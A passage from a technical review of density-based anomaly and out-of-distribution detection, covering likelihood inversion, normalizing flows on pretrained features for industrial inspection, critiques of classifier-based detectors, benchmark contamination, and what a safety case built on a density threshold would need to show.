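- The smallest lead among those detectors is greater than γ.

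They tried values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and of γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no dataset met both conditions.

Whether a result counts as an inversion depends on which detectors are compared, and the second condition is very strict. Suppose a flow scores 0.05, twelve detectors score 0.95 and one scores 0.06. The smallest lead is 0.01, so even this extreme case does not count. A milder case, the yeast dataset, did not count either. The flow scored 0.465, worse than guessing, and 7 of the 13 other detectors did better, but the smallest of their leads was 0.0002.

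The main finding still holds without the criterion. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, Yeast, and below 0.6 on only five. No detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by training a flow on images reduced to smaller sets of nearly independent components. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. With the datasets swapped, the same reduction lowered it from 0.993 to 0.862. Both results moved towards 0.5, as expected if the likelihood gap grows with dimension. But the inversion in the first case remained at 30 components, and 30 columns is an ordinary size for a table, so low dimension cannot be the whole explanation.

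The other proposed cause is weak correlation between columns. Kim and colleagues measured it indirectly, dividing the number of directions in which the data really vary by the number of columns, a ratio that is small when correlation is strong. It was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four example tables. However, a low ratio is apparently not enough to cause the inversion, because the flow also scored well (0.953) on CIFAR-10 features from a pretrained network, where the ratio was only about 4% (23 directions out of 512).

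### Flows on pretrained features

Industrial inspection suits density models because photographs of good parts are plentiful and defects are rare. According to *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025), DifferNet pioneered the approach by fitting a flow to features extracted from each image at several scales. A later system, CFlow-AD, estimates a likelihood at every position in the image, which also shows where the defect is.

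*PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version, first presented at a 2024 workshop. The system takes features from several layers of a pretrained network and combines those at each position with their neighbours. One trained layer adapts the result to industrial images, and a flow then gives each patch a likelihood. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs, its AUROC was 0.993, compared with about 0.991 for the older PatchCore, which measures the distance to stored features of good parts. On die-cast metal parts, PatchFlow was 95.8% accurate without training on any defective ones.

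However, flows have no consistent advantage over stored features. *Multi-Flow* (2025), which combines several views of an object, scored higher than PatchCore on one class of product (0.934 against 0.841) but lower on another (0.843 against 0.880). The choice of flow also matters. *A Comprehensive Library for Benchmarking Multi-class Visual Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports scores of 0.999 for CFlow-AD, 0.751 for another flow and 1.000 for PatchCore on MVTec AD's bottles.

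A production line is probably an unusually favourable setting, because the camera, lighting and part hardly change and engineers know roughly what defects look like. But density models of features can also work on more varied images. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a flow to the last features of a fixed classifier and rejects inputs with low density, without using class labels. In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging*, a flow on features from five stages of a classifier had an AUROC of 0.938 on a collection of medical images, compared with 0.881 for ViM, a detector that combines features and logits.

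Results depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* used ImageNet as the familiar data and four other collections as the unfamiliar data. With features from one transformer classifier, a diffusion model's likelihood averaged 0.952, or 0.964 when the model also used class labels, compared with 0.962 for ViM. With features from five other classifiers, the diffusion model's likelihood did worse than ViM.

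Features from MAE, a network trained without labels, lowered the average to 0.638. With these features, the likelihood scored 0.414 on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals. Two other detectors, one based on distance and one on unused feature directions, also scored below 0.5. Replacing pixels with features therefore does not always prevent inversion.

### What the replacements measure

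In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that classifier-based detectors have a basic flaw, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its own classes apart. A feature-based detector tests whether those features are unusual, and a logit-based detector tests whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input came from a different source.

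A classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537.

The features often contain the necessary information, but the detector doesn't isolate it. Li and colleagues used labelled unfamiliar images to choose how many feature directions to keep, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer could not choose them in advance.

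Anomaly detectors that rely on a classifier's logits can make two kinds of error. They can reject familiar photographs that show several objects, because these make the classifier unsure, and accept some unfamiliar images, such as striped textures, because the classifier labels them confidently. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

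These errors fell only slowly as models got larger. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets but lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that were corrupted or came from other sources. The loss outweighs the gain if the system should classify such images instead of rejecting them.

The criticism also applies to density models, because p(x) alone does not determine the ratio u(x)/p(x). In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect density model of the familiar values has an AUROC of about 0.855. A bad model centred far to the left scores higher, about 0.921, because it ranks values by how far right they lie, which is the ideal ranking here.

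They found a similar conflict in real features, where making a Gaussian model of ImageNet features fit worse steadily improved its detection of new classes. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* found the opposite with diffusion models on features from a different network, where a better fit went with better detection. The two results are compatible because the theory does not determine in general whether a better fit will help.

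*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply, though it complements the earlier work rather than opposing it. It investigates a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was one of the classes in the training data, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

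An AUROC below 0.5 can therefore come from a contaminated benchmark. Balachandran's test for this fault flagged 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated set-ups and one of 32 clean ones. Of 24 standard dataset pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the pair being hard rather than contaminated. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the standard results.

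The clean experiments support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a simple classifier given labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs could separate the two with AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector without such labels did as well.

### Density thresholds as safety evidence

Safety researchers kept the original plan's goal after its best-known method failed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, includes anomaly detection as a way to identify hazards and malicious use. That goal does not depend on any particular score, but anyone who uses a density threshold, whether on pixels or on a network's internal activations, has to show that the threshold detects the anomalies that matter.

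A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Familiar data alone can support one part of that argument, a limit on the false-alarm rate. Bomatter and colleagues prove that their method can keep this rate below a chosen limit if designers set the threshold on familiar images held out from training. The proof holds even if the flow is inaccurate, but it requires future familiar inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out images. The same reasoning applies to a likelihood threshold.

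The share of anomalies that the system misses is a different matter, because it depends on what the anomalies are. Bomatter and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways and tested four detectors on a model trained on the originals. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Latent-code test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
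| Frost | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Changed contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

A safety case for a likelihood threshold would have to name the expected anomalies, explain why each should have low density in the chosen pixels or features, and report how many of each kind the system catches at the threshold it will use. A general claim alone, such as that the threshold rejects "unfamiliar images", would obscure its failures on fog, blur and changed contrast.

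Some research already states such assumptions. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) looks for signs of unfamiliarity in the logits of classes other than the top one. Its theory assumes that an unfamiliar image shares local features with one known class but lacks the broader features of related classes. An engineer can check whether that is plausible for a particular system. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the learnability results make some assumption of this kind unavoidable.

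The safety case must also include a definition of which differences matter. Li and colleagues describe a training set with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If it contains as many dogs as cats, a model of how common each breed is will give a typical dog about one-hundredth the probability of a typical cat. That might suit a search for rare breeds, but it is useless for detecting other animals.

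The expected frequency of anomalies also matters. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a threshold catches 90% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10,000 inputs, it will raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. Operators who find that more than 99% of alarms are false may start to ignore them, so the safety case needs a plan for handling alarms.

If a detector catches all of 300 independent examples of one kind of anomaly, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of that kind. They can't infer a similar limit for kinds they did not test. For anomalies that nobody has foreseen, which Bishop's threshold was partly meant to catch, the safety case would need either a defensible assumption about their density or a safeguard that does not rely on detecting them.
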